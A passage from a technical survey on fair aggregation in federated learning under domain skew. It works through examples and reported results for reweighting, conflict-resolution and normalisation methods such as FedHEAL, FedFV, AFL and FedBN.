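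Equal distance is only a proxy for equal accuracy. The variance measures only how much the distances differ, so a model equally far from all clients scores better than one that is close to all of them but at slightly different distances. Two models at the same distance can also differ greatly in accuracy, because some parameters affect it more than others.

Solving this problem in every round would be expensive for a network with millions of parameters, so FedHEAL uses a substitute that needs one distance per client. The server computes d_k = ‖w_k − w‖², the squared length of client k's update, and adjusts the weights by

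Δp_k(t) = (1 − β) Δp_k(t − 1) + β d_k / Σ_j d_j,

p_k(t) = p_k(t − 1) + Δp_k(t),

after which it divides the weights by their sum. (In the full method, d_k includes only the parameter changes that FedHEAL keeps after discarding inconsistent ones.) The parameter β, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.4, controls how quickly the weights respond. If Δp_k starts at zero, the weights after the first round consist of about 71% of the old weights and 29% of the clients' shares of the total squared length.

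If those shares stayed constant, the weights would converge to them for any β above zero, and the clients' sample counts would eventually have no direct effect. This may explain why β had little effect in the Digits experiment, where mean accuracy stayed between 76.8% and 77.2% for all values from 0.2 to 1.

In the two-domain example, with four clients in one domain and one in the other, the substitute gives the same model as q-FFL with q = 1 (w = 0.386). Each domain's loss in this example is exactly half the squared distance from the shared model to the domain's optimum, so weighting by squared length is the same as weighting by loss. The two weightings differ when a client's loss includes a part that no model can remove. That part raises the loss but not the distance, which supports the argument that distance better reflects the room for improvement.

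FedHEAL's weak point is that it treats a long update as a sign of a neglected domain, when an update may also be long because the client took many steps. In the Digits experiment of Chen and colleagues, clients made ten passes over their data in batches of 64, so a USPS client took about 20 steps per round and an SVHN client about 120. FedHEAL's formula does not correct for this difference.

With a very small learning rate, a client's influence on the shared model would grow with the cube of its sample count, rather than the square as in FedAvg, so the weights would favour large clients even more. Dividing each update by its number of steps before measuring it, as FedNova does before averaging, might fix this.

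### Weighting by data share alone

F2DC's aggregation rule makes client k's weight proportional to σ(n_k/n − 0.4 d_k), where σ is the logistic function and d_k = √(C/2) · |n_k/n − 1/Q| for C labels and Q domains. The rule uses neither losses nor updates.

PACS has four domains and seven labels, so √(C/2) is 1.87 and 1/Q is 0.25. Consider two clients with 5% and 15% of the data:

- The smaller client has d = 1.87 × 0.20 = 0.374. The logistic function's input is 0.05 − 0.150 = −0.100, and its output is 0.475.
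- The larger client has d = 1.87 × 0.10 = 0.187. The input is 0.15 − 0.075 = 0.075, and the output is 0.519.

The ratio of their weights is 0.519/0.475 = 1.09, while FedAvg would give the larger client three times the weight of the smaller one.

Both terms of the "domain-aware aggregation" rule favour the larger client in this example, so the rule does not favour small clients. If both clients were ten times as large, the ratio would be 2.5, close to FedAvg's.

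On its own, the rule raised mean accuracy over FedAvg by 1.8 points on Office-Caltech and 2.0 on PACS. Added to F2DC's corrections to the network's features, it contributed 1.5 and 1.1 points. Those corrections alone raised the mean by about 9 points on each benchmark, so the rule accounts for a small part of the improvement.

### Losses that no model can lower

A client's loss may be high because its data are hard or badly labelled. Giving such a client extra weight helps it little and hurts the others. The example that Mohri and colleagues use to show an advantage of AFL also illustrates this problem. Two clients hold equal amounts of data, and every input is identical. The first client's label is always 1, while the second's is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

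A model trained on the average loss predicts label 1 with probability 0.75, which gives a loss of 0.288 on the first client and 0.837 on the second. AFL predicts 0.5, which gives both clients a loss of 0.693. This is the lowest loss possible for the second client, because its labels are coin tosses. However, it more than doubles the loss of the first client, whose labels a better-suited model could predict perfectly.

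One response, from *FOCUS* (2022), is to define fairness as equal excess risk across clients, where a client's excess risk is its loss minus the lowest loss any model could reach on its data. In the coin-toss example, the larger of the two clients' excess risks is smallest when the model predicts label 1 with probability 0.8. Both clients then have an excess risk of 0.223, and the first has a lower loss than under ordinary training. Relative to ordinary training, this moves the model in the opposite direction from AFL.

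Nobody knows the unavoidable error of real data. As with the loss gap of Erraji and colleagues, an estimate from a small client's own model would be too high, so the client would get less weight than it needs.

### Noisy and hostile clients

Methods that favour clients with high losses also favour clients with faulty data, because a client with many wrong labels reports a high loss however good the model is. A hostile client could also exploit the rule by overstating its loss. In q-FedAvg each client multiplies its own update by F_k^q, so with q = 5 a client that overstates its loss tenfold gets 100,000 times the weight. The next shared model would be almost a copy of that client's model. FedHEAL has a similar weakness because its weights depend on the squared length of each update, which is 100 times as large for an update ten times as long.

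Defences against hostile clients tend to do the opposite, reducing the influence of outliers. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *DFedReweighting*, study federations without a server, in which clients exchange models directly with their neighbours. To resist attacks, each client tests the models it receives on some of its own data and gives zero weight to any whose loss is above the average. Under domain skew, an honest neighbour from an unusual domain could easily fail this test, because its model fits the receiving client's data badly.

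To improve fairness, the same framework gives more weight to received models that are accurate on the client's own data. Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with a version of q-FFL adapted to their setting, using handwritten digits and giving each client only four of the ten labels. The variance of accuracy across clients was 107 with plain averaging. With q-FFL it was 189 at q = 0.01, 221 at q = 0.1 and 14 at q = 0.5, and mean accuracy fell by about 5 points at the two smaller values. Their rule had a variance of 4 and the highest mean accuracy.

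This is limited evidence against q-FFL, which Li and colleagues designed for a server and a single shared model. Zhang and colleagues' rule instead lets each client favour models that already suit its own data, so clients may end up with quite different models. The evidence also concerns label skew, where clients can gain a lot by specialising in their own labels.

A bound on the weights limits the damage that one client can do. AFL allows the server to restrict λ to a chosen set of mixtures, such as those in which no client's weight exceeds twice its share of the data, and the χ² penalty discourages extreme weights. F2DC's weights are bounded by design. On PACS, no client can have more than about 1.34 times the weight of another, even if it misreports how much data it holds.

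A bound also limits how much reweighting can help honest clients. In the two-domain example, a cap at twice the data share gives the second domain a weight of 0.4, and the model settles at w = 0.4. The second domain's loss is then 0.18, compared with 0.125 under AFL without the cap.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, describe fairness and robustness to such attacks as competing constraints when clients' data differ, and propose personalised models as a way out. The federation trains a shared model w as usual. Each client also trains its own model v_k, which minimises

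F_k(v_k) + (λ/2) ‖v_k − w‖².

Here λ is a penalty strength rather than a mixture weight. A larger λ keeps the client's model closer to the shared one, leaving it less room to specialise. In the two-domain example with w = 0.2 and λ = 1, the personal models are 0.1 and 0.6, and the losses fall from 0.02 and 0.32 to 0.005 and 0.08. The ratio between the losses is still 16, but the difference is only a quarter as large.

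This eases the conflict because the server can discount suspicious updates without leaving an unusual but honest client with a poor model. But it gives up the original aim of one shared model that serves everyone. For example, a hospital that joins without labelled data cannot train a personal model, so it would still depend on the shared one.

*Convergence-Privacy-Fairness Trade-Off in Personalized Federated Learning* (2025) extends Ditto with differential privacy and finds that the added noise can affect both convergence and the fairness of the personal models. In its experiments, the extension beat other differentially private personalised methods by more than 32.71% in fairness and 9.66% in accuracy. These comparisons don't measure how much the noise itself reduces fairness.

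### The cost in average accuracy

FedAvg's objective is the average training loss, so a different objective cannot reach a lower average if training finds the minimum of each. In the two-domain example, the average rises from 0.080 under FedAvg to 0.125 under AFL. This increase would almost vanish if one network could fit every domain.

Test accuracy does not have to follow this pattern, because a model with a lower average training loss may do worse on new examples, and because researchers usually stop training before the model reaches a minimum. On the vehicle sensor data, q-FFL greatly improved accuracy for the worst-served clients without lowering the average, while AFL lowered the average by 2 points on the census data. The apparent drop also depends on whether researchers average accuracy over examples or over domains.

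*Learning Heterogeneous Performance-Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a trade-off in which more fairness often means lower performance. Its method trains a second network that generates a model for any chosen balance between the two, so each client can choose its own. However, its experiments concern fairness between demographic groups within each client's data, and balancing performance across clients from different domains may be easier or harder.

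Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt (2025) are more optimistic in *FAIRVAR*. They add a penalty on the variance of the clients' gradients to the training objective, in an exact and an approximate version. Both versions consistently reduced the variance of client accuracies, with mean accuracy similar to or higher than that of existing fairness methods. But if those methods had already lost accuracy compared with FedAvg, matching them would not mean that fairness had improved without a loss of accuracy.

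## Conflicting client updates and ways to resolve them

Reweighting changes how much each client's update counts but not its direction. Two clients' updates may move the same parameters in opposite directions, so a step that helps one client hurts the other. Some methods therefore change the updates before the server averages them. FedFV removes the parts of updates that oppose one another, and FedHEAL discards updates to individual parameters.

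### When two updates conflict

A client update is a list of numbers, one per parameter, so one can picture it as an arrow. Local training moved the client's model along this arrow, which suggests that the client's loss falls in that direction. If the server moves the shared model by a small step s, client k's loss changes by roughly

−c (s · Δ_k),

where Δ_k is the client's update, c is a positive constant, and the dot product s · Δ_k multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A positive dot product means that the step lowers the client's loss, and a negative one means that it raises it. This is a first-order estimate. It holds only for short steps, and only if the update points straight down the slope of the client's loss.

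Wang, Fan and colleagues, who proposed FedFV in 2021, define two clients as conflicting if the dot product of their updates is negative. *CRAFT* (2026), which describes another method for resolving conflicts, instead compares each client's update with the server's combined update. The second definition is more relevant to fairness, because a client is harmed only if the combined update conflicts with its own.

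Suppose a model has two parameters and two equally weighted clients send the updates A = (4, 1) and B = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −4 + 1 = −3, so they conflict. Their average is (1.5, 1), and its dot product with B is −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, so the averaged step raises B's loss.

The server can avoid this by projecting each update onto the plane at right angles to the other, which removes exactly the part that opposes the other client:

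A′ = A − (A·B / B·B) B = (4, 1) + 1.5 (−1, 1) = (2.5, 2.5),

B′ = B − (A·B / A·A) A = (−1, 1) + 0.176 (4, 1) = (−0.29, 1.18).

The average of A′ and B′ is (1.10, 1.84), which lowers both losses. The table compares this step with others the server could take.

| Server's step | Vector | Dot product with A | Dot product with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (1.5, 1) | 7 | −0.5 |
| Average of the projected updates | (1.10, 1.84) | 6.25 | 0.74 |
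| The same, shortened to the length of the plain average | (0.93, 1.55) | 5.26 | 0.62 |
| Smallest change to the plain average that does not raise B's loss | (1.25, 1.25) | 6.25 | 0 |

Client A gains less under every alternative than under plain averaging. The last row shows the idea behind *FedPCD* (Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri, 2026), which leaves the plain average unchanged unless some client would make too little progress, and then changes the average's direction as little as possible.

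### Why unequal lengths make conflict harmful

Conflict between two clients does not by itself mean that averaging hurts one of them. If the updates have weights p_A and p_B and an angle θ greater than 90° between them, the averaged step raises B's loss only if

p_A ‖A‖ |cos θ| > p_B ‖B‖.

When the updates from clients A and B have equal weights and lengths, averaging them cannot raise B's loss to first order, because |cos θ| is at most 1. In the example, the weights are equal, but A's update has length 4.12 and B's has length 1.41. Since cos θ is −0.51, A's length times |cos θ| is 2.10, about 1.5 times B's length, so B's loss rises. If A's update were two thirds as long, B's loss would stop rising, although the updates would still conflict.

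Wang, Fan and colleagues attribute unfairness to conflicts between client updates combined with large differences in the updates' lengths. Clients that take more local steps tend to send longer updates, so dividing each update by its number of steps, as FedNova does, would remove some of the unfairness without projection.

With more than two clients, the average update can conflict with a client's update even when all updates have equal length. Suppose two clients send (1, 0) and a third sends (−0.6, 0.8). All three updates have length 1, but their average, (0.47, 0.27), has a dot product of −0.07 with the third update. The two similar clients outweigh the third, as three similar domains outweighed the outlier in the earlier four-domain example.

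### How FedFV removes conflicts

FedFV applies the projection to every pair of conflicting updates in a round:

1. Each participating client sends its update and its training loss.
2. The server sorts the clients from lowest to highest loss.
3. The server takes each update in turn and compares it with the other clients' original updates in that order. Whenever the dot product is negative, it removes the opposing part.
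4. A share α of the clients, those with the highest losses, keep their original updates. With α = 1, every client does, and the method reduces to plain averaging.
5. The server averages the results and rescales the average to the length that the plain average would have had, since projection can lengthen it.

The order of the projections matters because each one can partly undo those before it. Each update's last projection is against the client with the highest loss, if the two conflict at that point. Wang, Fan and colleagues prove that the later a client comes in the order, the smaller the upper bound on its conflict with the final average. The proof assumes that every update conflicts with every other at each step.

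Without that assumption, FedFV can still hurt the last client in the order. Suppose A = (−2, 1, 0.2) and B = (−2, −1, 0.2) come from similar domains, and C = (5, 0, 0.2) comes from a third domain and has the highest loss. A step along the third parameter alone would help all three. With α = 0, FedFV instead arrives at (−0.18, 0.40, 0.44) before rescaling. The dot products of this step with A, B and C are 0.85, 0.05 and −0.82, so it hurts C, the client that the order is meant to protect. This happens because projecting C's update against A and B makes its dot product with the original C negative.

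Letting C keep its original update prevents this, but the step then raises A's and B's losses. The share α therefore works much like extra weight for the clients with the highest losses.

Su, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-dimensional Fair Federated Learning*, use the same loss-based order with a stricter test. Their server adjusts a pair of updates if their cosine similarity is below a target. The target is a moving average of the pair's similarity in earlier rounds and never falls below zero. They aim mainly for fairness between demographic groups, and secondarily for even performance across clients.

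### Conflicts with absent clients

In most federations, only some clients take part in each round, and the combined update may conflict with the updates that absent clients would have sent. FedFV estimates those missing updates from the last one each absent client sent. For each of a fixed number of past rounds, it adds up the stored updates that conflict with the combined update, then removes the part of the combined update that opposes that sum. It handles the most recent round last to give recent updates more protection.

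This step can bring back conflicts the server has just removed. In the two-client example, suppose an absent client's last update was (1, −2). Projecting (1.10, 1.84) against it gives (1.62, 0.81), which no longer hurts the absent client but has a dot product of −0.81 with B. B now loses more than it would have under plain averaging. No update could help all three clients here, so which client loses depends on the order of the projections. Stored updates also go out of date as the shared model changes.

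### What the convergence guarantee covers

Wang, Fan and colleagues prove that, for convex losses and small enough steps, FedFV reaches either the minimum of the average loss or a Pareto-stationary point. At a Pareto-stationary point, some weighted average of the clients' gradients is zero, so no small step lowers every client's loss. The theorem for more than two kinds of clients also assumes that the projected average gradient stays within 60° of the original average gradient and has no larger a norm.

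A Pareto-stationary point need not be fair. In the earlier example with one parameter and two domains, whose optima are 0 and 1, every w between 0 and 1 is Pareto-stationary, including FedAvg's solution at 0.2 and AFL's at 0.5. The two domains' updates point in opposite directions there, so projecting each against the other gives zero, and the guarantee of Pareto stationarity holds equally for all these points. Irshaid and colleagues note that such a point can arise when clients' nonzero gradients cancel.

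Because FedFV rescales its step to the length of the plain average of the updates, the step is zero whenever that average is zero. The method therefore cannot leave a point where equally weighted averaging has fully converged. In practice, the average never quite reaches zero, because clients train on random batches and the server picks different clients in each round. FedFV can change the path and endpoint of training, but unlike AFL and q-FFL, it does not define a fairer objective.

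### FedFV's results under label skew

Wang, Fan and colleagues tested FedFV under label skew, not domain skew. In one experiment, they divided the CIFAR-10 photographs among 100 clients so that each held only a few of the ten classes, and the server sampled 10% of the clients in each round. The table gives client accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. (They label the spread "variance", but the figures are standard deviations.)

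| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Worst 5% of clients | Best 5% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 46.85 | 12.57 | 19.84 | 69.28 |
| q-FFL, q = 5 | 45.25 | 9.59 | 26.56 | 63.60 |
| FedFV, participating clients only | 48.57 | 10.97 | 28.32 | 69.76 |
| FedFV, with ten rounds of stored updates | 50.42 | 9.70 | 32.24 | 69.68 |

FedFV made accuracy about as even across clients as q-FFL did, without lowering accuracy for the best-served clients as q-FFL did. It raised accuracy for the worst-served clients by about 12 points over FedAvg, and roughly a third of that gain came from the stored updates.

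The tuning probably favoured FedFV somewhat, because the researchers report the best result of each method and list up to 24 combinations of settings for FedFV, compared with six for q-FFL. But Irshaid and colleagues also found a large gain when they ran FedFV as a baseline. With labels distributed very unevenly across clients and five of 100 clients taking part in each round, it raised mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.09% to 61.45%, and accuracy for the worst tenth of clients from 18.74% to 33.88%.

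In a smaller experiment, the results depended heavily on α. Three clients each held images of one kind of clothing, and all three took part in every round.

| Method | Shirt | Pullover | T-shirt | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 64.26 | 87.03 | 89.97 | 80.42 | 11.50 |
| AFL | 76.57 | 78.77 | 79.09 | 78.14 | 1.12 |
| FedFV, α = 0 | 61.06 | 89.31 | 91.06 | 80.48 | 13.76 |
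| FedFV, α = 2/3 | 77.91 | 81.46 | 81.46 | 80.28 | 1.77 |

Removing every conflict made the model less fair than FedAvg, and the shirt client, already the worst served, lost 3 points. When only the best-served client's update changed (α = 2/3), the shirt client gained almost 14 points and the mean barely changed. So the improvement came from limiting the best-served client's update while keeping the others in full, rather than from removing conflict.

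The loss-based order helped. With α = 0 on the same data, the standard deviation was 13.76 with FedFV's order, 20.14 with a random order and 22.05 with the reverse order, all above FedAvg's 11.50.

### Does removing conflict make a model fairer?

Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues (2026) tested the reasoning behind these methods in *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement*, using the operator UPGrad. It changes each client's update as little as is needed to stop it opposing any other client's, then averages the results. Unlike pairwise projection, this guarantees a step with no negative dot product with any client's update, however many clients there are. They compared UPGrad with FedAvg using the same client weights and step length, so that only the direction differed.

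Keeping the update the same length as the plain average matters because UPGrad's raw step was up to three times as long. Without this correction, a method in effect trains with a higher learning rate, which may explain some of its gain.

The experiments used three kinds of label skew. Twenty clients held CIFAR-10 data with uneven mixes of labels, five clients held two CIFAR-10 classes each with no overlap, and twenty clients held uneven mixes of 37 pet breeds. The table shows how often pairs of updates conflicted, how often FedAvg's average conflicted with at least one client's update, and how much accuracy UPGrad added.

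| Data | Conflicting pairs in a typical round | Rounds in which FedAvg's average opposed a client | Change in accuracy from UPGrad, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no shared classes | 99% | 1 of 900 | −0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven mixes | 57% | 63 of 900 | +0.78 |
| Pet breeds, uneven mixes | 37% | 0 of 400 | +0.52 |

Resolving conflicts brought no gain on the data where client updates conflicted most. Almost every pair of updates conflicted there, but FedAvg's average almost never conflicted with a client's update. The clients held equal amounts of data, which probably helped, since conflict does less harm between updates of similar length.

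The number of conflicting pairs is also a poor measure of how serious the conflict is. When Gwardys and colleagues gave 20 clients nearly the same mix of labels, half of the pairs still conflicted. In a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, two barely related update vectors are about as likely to have a slightly negative dot product as a slightly positive one.

UPGrad's gains on pet breeds and CIFAR-10 both depended on the training setup. The gain on pet breeds shrank to 0.07 points when clients trained on all their images, a fifth of which the original setup had left unused. The gain on CIFAR-10 disappeared when only half of the clients took part in each round. Weighting all clients equally, without considering conflict, matched the gain on CIFAR-10 and exceeded the gain on pet breeds. UPGrad had shifted weight toward smaller clients, so its gains may have come mainly from reweighting.

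The evidence on fairness was weak. Accuracy for the worst-served client rose by 1.64 points on CIFAR-10 with uneven mixes, but no fairness result remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

One reason may be that a client's update poorly approximates the gradient of its loss. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data mixes across clients, the typical cosine between a client's update and the true gradient at the shared model fell from 0.85 in the first round to 0.28 in the last. A server that removes every conflict between updates may therefore still raise some clients' losses. Direct measurements showed that UPGrad's step raised the losses of 2.4 of the 20 clients per round on average, compared with 7.9 for FedAvg's step. This benefit within rounds did not produce a detectably fairer final model.

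These results weaken the claim that conflict explains why one client does worse than another. They do not settle the question for FedFV, which also uses client losses and stored updates. The results are for label skew, and domain skew might produce conflicts that matter more.

### FedHEAL's filter for single parameters

FedFV treats a client's update as a single vector, so one dot product determines what happens to all its parameters. Chen and colleagues argue that this still lets unimportant changes outweigh important ones. A parameter may matter a lot to a neglected domain but little to the others, whose small changes to it then dilute the neglected client's update. FedHEAL tries to remove those small changes before averaging.

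Chen and colleagues judge a parameter's importance by how consistently a client's updates move it in the same direction, which they call parameter update consistency. They trained a ResNet-10 with four clients from different domains and recorded whether each update raised or lowered each parameter. In one randomly chosen layer, almost half of the parameters moved in the same direction in more than 90 of 100 rounds. The pattern continued in the last ten rounds, when the shared model had nearly stopped improving. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shared model had not adapted to the clients' domains, so each client had to make the same correction repeatedly.

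For each client k and parameter i, the server keeps the share of rounds, l_ki, in which the client raised the parameter (or left it unchanged). The consistency of the current update is

c_ki = l_ki if the update raises the parameter, and 1 − l_ki if it lowers it.

The server keeps the update if c_ki is at least a threshold h, and discards it otherwise. It then rescales the aggregation weights of the remaining clients so that they sum to 1 for that parameter:

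q_ki = I(c_ki ≥ h) p_k / Σ_j I(c_ji ≥ h) p_j,

where I is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Each parameter thus has its own set of client weights. The p_k here are FedHEAL's distance-based weights.

Suppose four clients with equal weight send the changes −0.01, +0.01, −0.02 and +0.04 for one parameter. FedAvg moves the parameter by their average, 0.005. If only the last client's update passes the filter, that client gets all the weight and the parameter moves by 0.04, eight times as far.

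### What the filter discards

Chen and colleagues want to discard unimportant parameters, which they describe as those whose direction keeps changing from round to round. Their formula doesn't do this at the thresholds they chose, 0.3 for Digits and 0.4 for Office-Caltech. A parameter that a client raises in half the rounds has a consistency of 0.5 whichever way it moves, so it is always kept. The table shows what happens to steadier parameters.

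| Share of rounds in which the client raised the parameter | Consistency of a rise | Consistency of a fall | Discarded at 0.3 | Discarded at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 65% | 0.65 | 0.35 | Nothing | Falls |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | Falls | Falls |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.05 | Falls | Falls |

The filter keeps every change to parameters with no steady direction. For parameters that do have one, it discards only the occasional change that goes against the client's own history. To discard unsteady parameters, the threshold would have to be above 0.5.

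In the example with four clients, suppose the first three send small changes because the parameter hardly matters to them, and the direction of these changes varies at random. This is the dilution that Chen and colleagues want to prevent. But all four updates pass at a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4, so the parameter moves by 0.005, as under FedAvg. Only the last client would pass at a threshold of 0.6. For the same to happen at 0.3, the first three updates would all have to reverse a steady trend in the same round. Each client makes such reversals in fewer than 30% of rounds, so if they occur independently, all three coincide in less than 3% of rounds.

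A consistent update direction is also weak evidence that the shared model serves a client poorly. When FedAvg has converged, the weighted client updates cancel, but the individual updates do not vanish. In the two-domain example, FedAvg converges to w = 0.2. In every round at that point, the first domain's update lowers the parameter by 0.2 with a weight of 0.8, and the second domain's update raises it by 0.8 with a weight of 0.2. Both updates are perfectly consistent across rounds, so the filter keeps both and the model does not change.

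When the global model is a compromise between clients, their updates push it steadily in opposite directions, and the well-served client pushes as steadily as the neglected one. The neglected client can therefore be identified by the length of its update but not by its sign, which is why FedHEAL's distance-based weights are better placed to help it.

Discarding reversals may still be useful. If a client has raised a parameter in 95% of rounds, an occasional fall is plausibly noise from its random batches, and removing it would make training smoother. But the rule can introduce a bias. Suppose a client raises a parameter by 0.01 in eight rounds out of ten and lowers it by 0.04 in the other two, for a net change of zero. At either threshold, the filter keeps the eight rises and discards the two falls, so the client's contribution drifts upward.

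The filter may well have improved accuracy in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but their explanation does not match the rule they used. They also say FedHEAL is sensitive to its settings and can become unstable if these are poorly chosen.

### FedPW and the timing of protection

*Rethinking Fair Federated Learning from Parameter and Client View* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FedPW, which also combines a parameter filter with client weights. The server masks parameters it classifies as redundant and rescales the important ones, which is meant to stop redundant updates from conflicting with critical ones.

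Methods such as AFL and q-FFL give more weight to poorly served clients throughout training. Guan and colleagues argue that this holds back the training of the shared model, which lowers accuracy and can even make the model less fair. FedPW instead adapts the weights to the phase of training, using the direction of each client's update and changes in that client's performance.

The argument is plausible for neural networks. Early in training, all clients may need the same general features, such as edges and shapes, and a server that puts most of the weight on a few clients learns these from less data. If training stops after a fixed number of rounds, the clients with little weight might end up with a worse model than FedAvg would have given them.

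Constantly protecting the worst-off clients, as AFL is designed to do, can lower their accuracy, as one of the baseline comparisons by Irshaid and colleagues shows. On CIFAR-10 with very uneven labels and 5% of clients in each round, AFL reached a mean accuracy of 26.82%, compared with 48.09% for FedAvg. Accuracy for the worst tenth of clients was also lower, at 7.19% against 18.74%. Low participation may be part of the reason, since AFL used the losses of only five clients at a time. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, AFL did raise the accuracy of the worst tenth, from 30.40% to 34.49%.

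It is less clear whether FedPW's timing solves the problem. In the same comparison on Fashion-MNIST, it raised the accuracy of the worst tenth of clients from 44.73% to 55.55% with moderately uneven labels. On CIFAR-10 with very uneven labels, it was no better than FedAvg, with a mean accuracy of 46.91% and 18.66% for the worst tenth. These experiments used label skew, but Guan and colleagues also report gains on data from several domains.

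### Layers and directions as units

Two client updates can agree overall and still conflict within a layer of the network. If one client sends (3, 1) and another sends (3, −1), where each number stands for a layer, the dot product of the whole updates is 8, but the dot product for the second layer is −1. A method that checks only the whole updates would miss this conflict.

*FedLF*, published in 2024, works layer by layer for this reason. According to Irshaid and colleagues, it searches for an update direction that lowers every client's loss and adds an explicit fairness term. In their comparison, its results depended heavily on the task. On CIFAR-10 with very uneven labels and 5% participation, it raised mean accuracy from FedAvg's 48.09% to 65.59%, and accuracy for the worst tenth of clients from 18.74% to 38.58%. On CIFAR-100, its mean accuracy was 8.32%, slightly below FedAvg's 9.08%,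 and its accuracy for the worst tenth was zero.

Chang, He and Hao (2026), in *Fisher-Informed Parameterwise Aggregation for Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Data*, instead measure how much each client's loss depends on each direction in parameter space. They use the Fisher information matrix H_k, which describes how sharply the model's fit to client k's data worsens as the parameters move. Their method, FIPA, replaces the single weight p_k with a matrix:

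B_k = p_k H⁺ H_k, where H = Σ_k p_k H_k,

and the server adds Σ_k B_k Δ_k to the shared model. Here H⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a form of matrix division that also works when H has no ordinary inverse. A client has much influence on the directions that matter to it and little on the others.

In the example with A = (4, 1) and B = (−1, 1), suppose that A's loss depends almost only on the first parameter and B's almost only on the second. FIPA then moves the model by about (4, 1), which matches each client's update in the parameter that affects its loss. The updates still conflict over the first parameter, but that parameter barely affects B's loss, so conflicting updates do not always mean that the clients' interests conflict.

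FIPA does not aim at fairness, however. For example, if two equally weighted clients have losses 9w²/2 and (w − 1)²/2 and each trains to its own optimum, FedAvg moves the model to w = 0.5 and FIPA moves it to w = 0.1, which minimizes the average loss. The first client's loss is 1.125 under FedAvg and 0.045 under FIPA, while the second client's rises from 0.125 to 0.405. FIPA corrects FedAvg's averaging error, but it gives the most influence to the client whose loss is most sensitive to parameter changes.

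Sending the full matrix would be impossible for a large network, so each client sends only its leading eigenvectors, the directions in which changing the parameters most affects the model's outputs on its data. Each eigenvector has as many entries as the model has parameters. For a network with about 100,000 parameters, Chang and colleagues keep fewer than 200 eigenvectors, but the upload can still be up to 200 times as large as the model. They therefore train with an ordinary method for 1,000 rounds and use FIPA only for a short final phase. For a larger network, they apply it only to the last layers, which contain 4.4% of the parameters.

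In one experiment with very uneven labels, 15 rounds of FIPA on a small network raised the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 60.66%, compared with 51.12% for 15 more rounds of FedAvg. Chang and colleagues report overall rather than per-client accuracy for these image experiments, so it is unclear whether the worst-served clients benefited.

### The clash with secure aggregation

Many federations would prefer, for privacy, that the server never see an individual client's update. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic technique that hides these updates from the server. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number for every parameter, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each message looks random to the server, but the random numbers cancel when the server adds up the messages, leaving the exact sum of the updates.

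FedAvg needs only this sum. The q-FFL algorithm also works, because its server needs only the sums of two quantities that clients calculate themselves. The conflict methods are different:

- FedFV needs the dot products between clients' updates, each client's loss and the stored updates of absent clients.
- FedHEAL's server keeps a history of every client's direction for every parameter.
- FIPA's server combines each client's update with that client's eigenvectors, and Chang and colleagues warn that the extra information may carry privacy risks of its own.

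Chen and colleagues present FedHEAL as privacy-friendly because clients send only their ordinary updates. This is an advantage over methods that also share features or need additional data, but FedHEAL's server must see each client's update, which secure aggregation hides.

FedHEAL's filter might still work with some changes. Each client can track its own update history and decide which of its updates pass. For each parameter, the server then needs only the sum of the weighted updates that passed and the sum of their weights, and secure aggregation can provide both at roughly twice the communication. However, if only one client's update passes for a parameter, dividing the first sum by the second gives that exact update. In the example with four clients, the server could recover the value +0.04 but not identify which client sent it.

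FedFV is harder to adapt to secure aggregation. Its result for the participating clients is a weighted sum of their original updates, and the weights depend only on the clients' losses and the dot products between updates. If a separate protocol could reveal these losses and dot products, the server could tell each client its weight and then collect a secure sum. But the dot products would reveal which clients have similar data, and hospitals or companies may want to keep that private.

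## Domain bias in normalisation layers, features and the classifier

Reweighting and projection treat a network as a single list of parameters. But parameters have different functions, and averaging them can harm a neglected domain differently at different depths. In ResNet-10, a normalisation layer follows each convolutional layer, and the classifier comes last. Several methods address the harm in one of these parts, often by leaving that part out of the server's average.

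### Averaged statistics in batch normalisation

A convolutional layer produces many channels, each a map of how strongly one pattern, such as an edge, appears across the image. Brighter images or images with more contrast tend to give larger values. Batch normalisation corrects for this by replacing each value v in a channel with

γ (v − μ) / s + β,

where μ and s are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned parameters. During training, μ and s come from the current batch of images. The layer also keeps a running average of the mean and variance, which it uses when it later has to classify a single image. Under FedAvg, the server averages these stored statistics across clients along with everything else.

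Suppose one channel has mean 2 and variance 1 on dark images, and mean 10 and variance 9 on bright images. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each domain's values after normalisation with γ = 1 and β = 0.

| Statistics used | Dark images | Bright images |
|---|---|---|
| Each domain's own | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Averaged with equal weights (mean 6, variance 5) | −1.8 and 0.4 | 1.8 and 1.3 |
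| Averaged with 80% of the weight on the dark domain (mean 3.6, variance 2.6) | −1.0 and 0.6 | 4.0 and 1.9 |
| All images pooled (mean 6, variance 21) | −0.9 and 0.2 | 0.9 and 0.7 |

The next step in the network usually sets negative values to zero. If the values are normally distributed, normalising each domain with its own statistics keeps half of its values. Normalising with the equally weighted average keeps 91% of the values from bright images and almost none from dark ones, so the channel carries almost no information about dark images. With unequal weights, the values from the domain with less weight are centred further from zero.

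Pooled statistics also fit poorly, because no single mean can centre both domains. During local training, each batch comes from one domain, so the later layers are trained on centred values. They do not receive centred values when the shared model is tested.

*FedBN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lets each client keep its own batch normalisation layers, including γ and β, while the server averages everything else. The paper illustrates this with two clients that fit a cosine curve to inputs with different variances. Averaging both the weight and the normalisation parameter gave a high error, but the model performed very well when it used the averaged weight with the client's own normalisation parameter.

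They then trained AlexNet, with normalisation layers added, on image benchmarks with one client per domain. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Benchmark | Domain | Local-only training | FedAvg | FedBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
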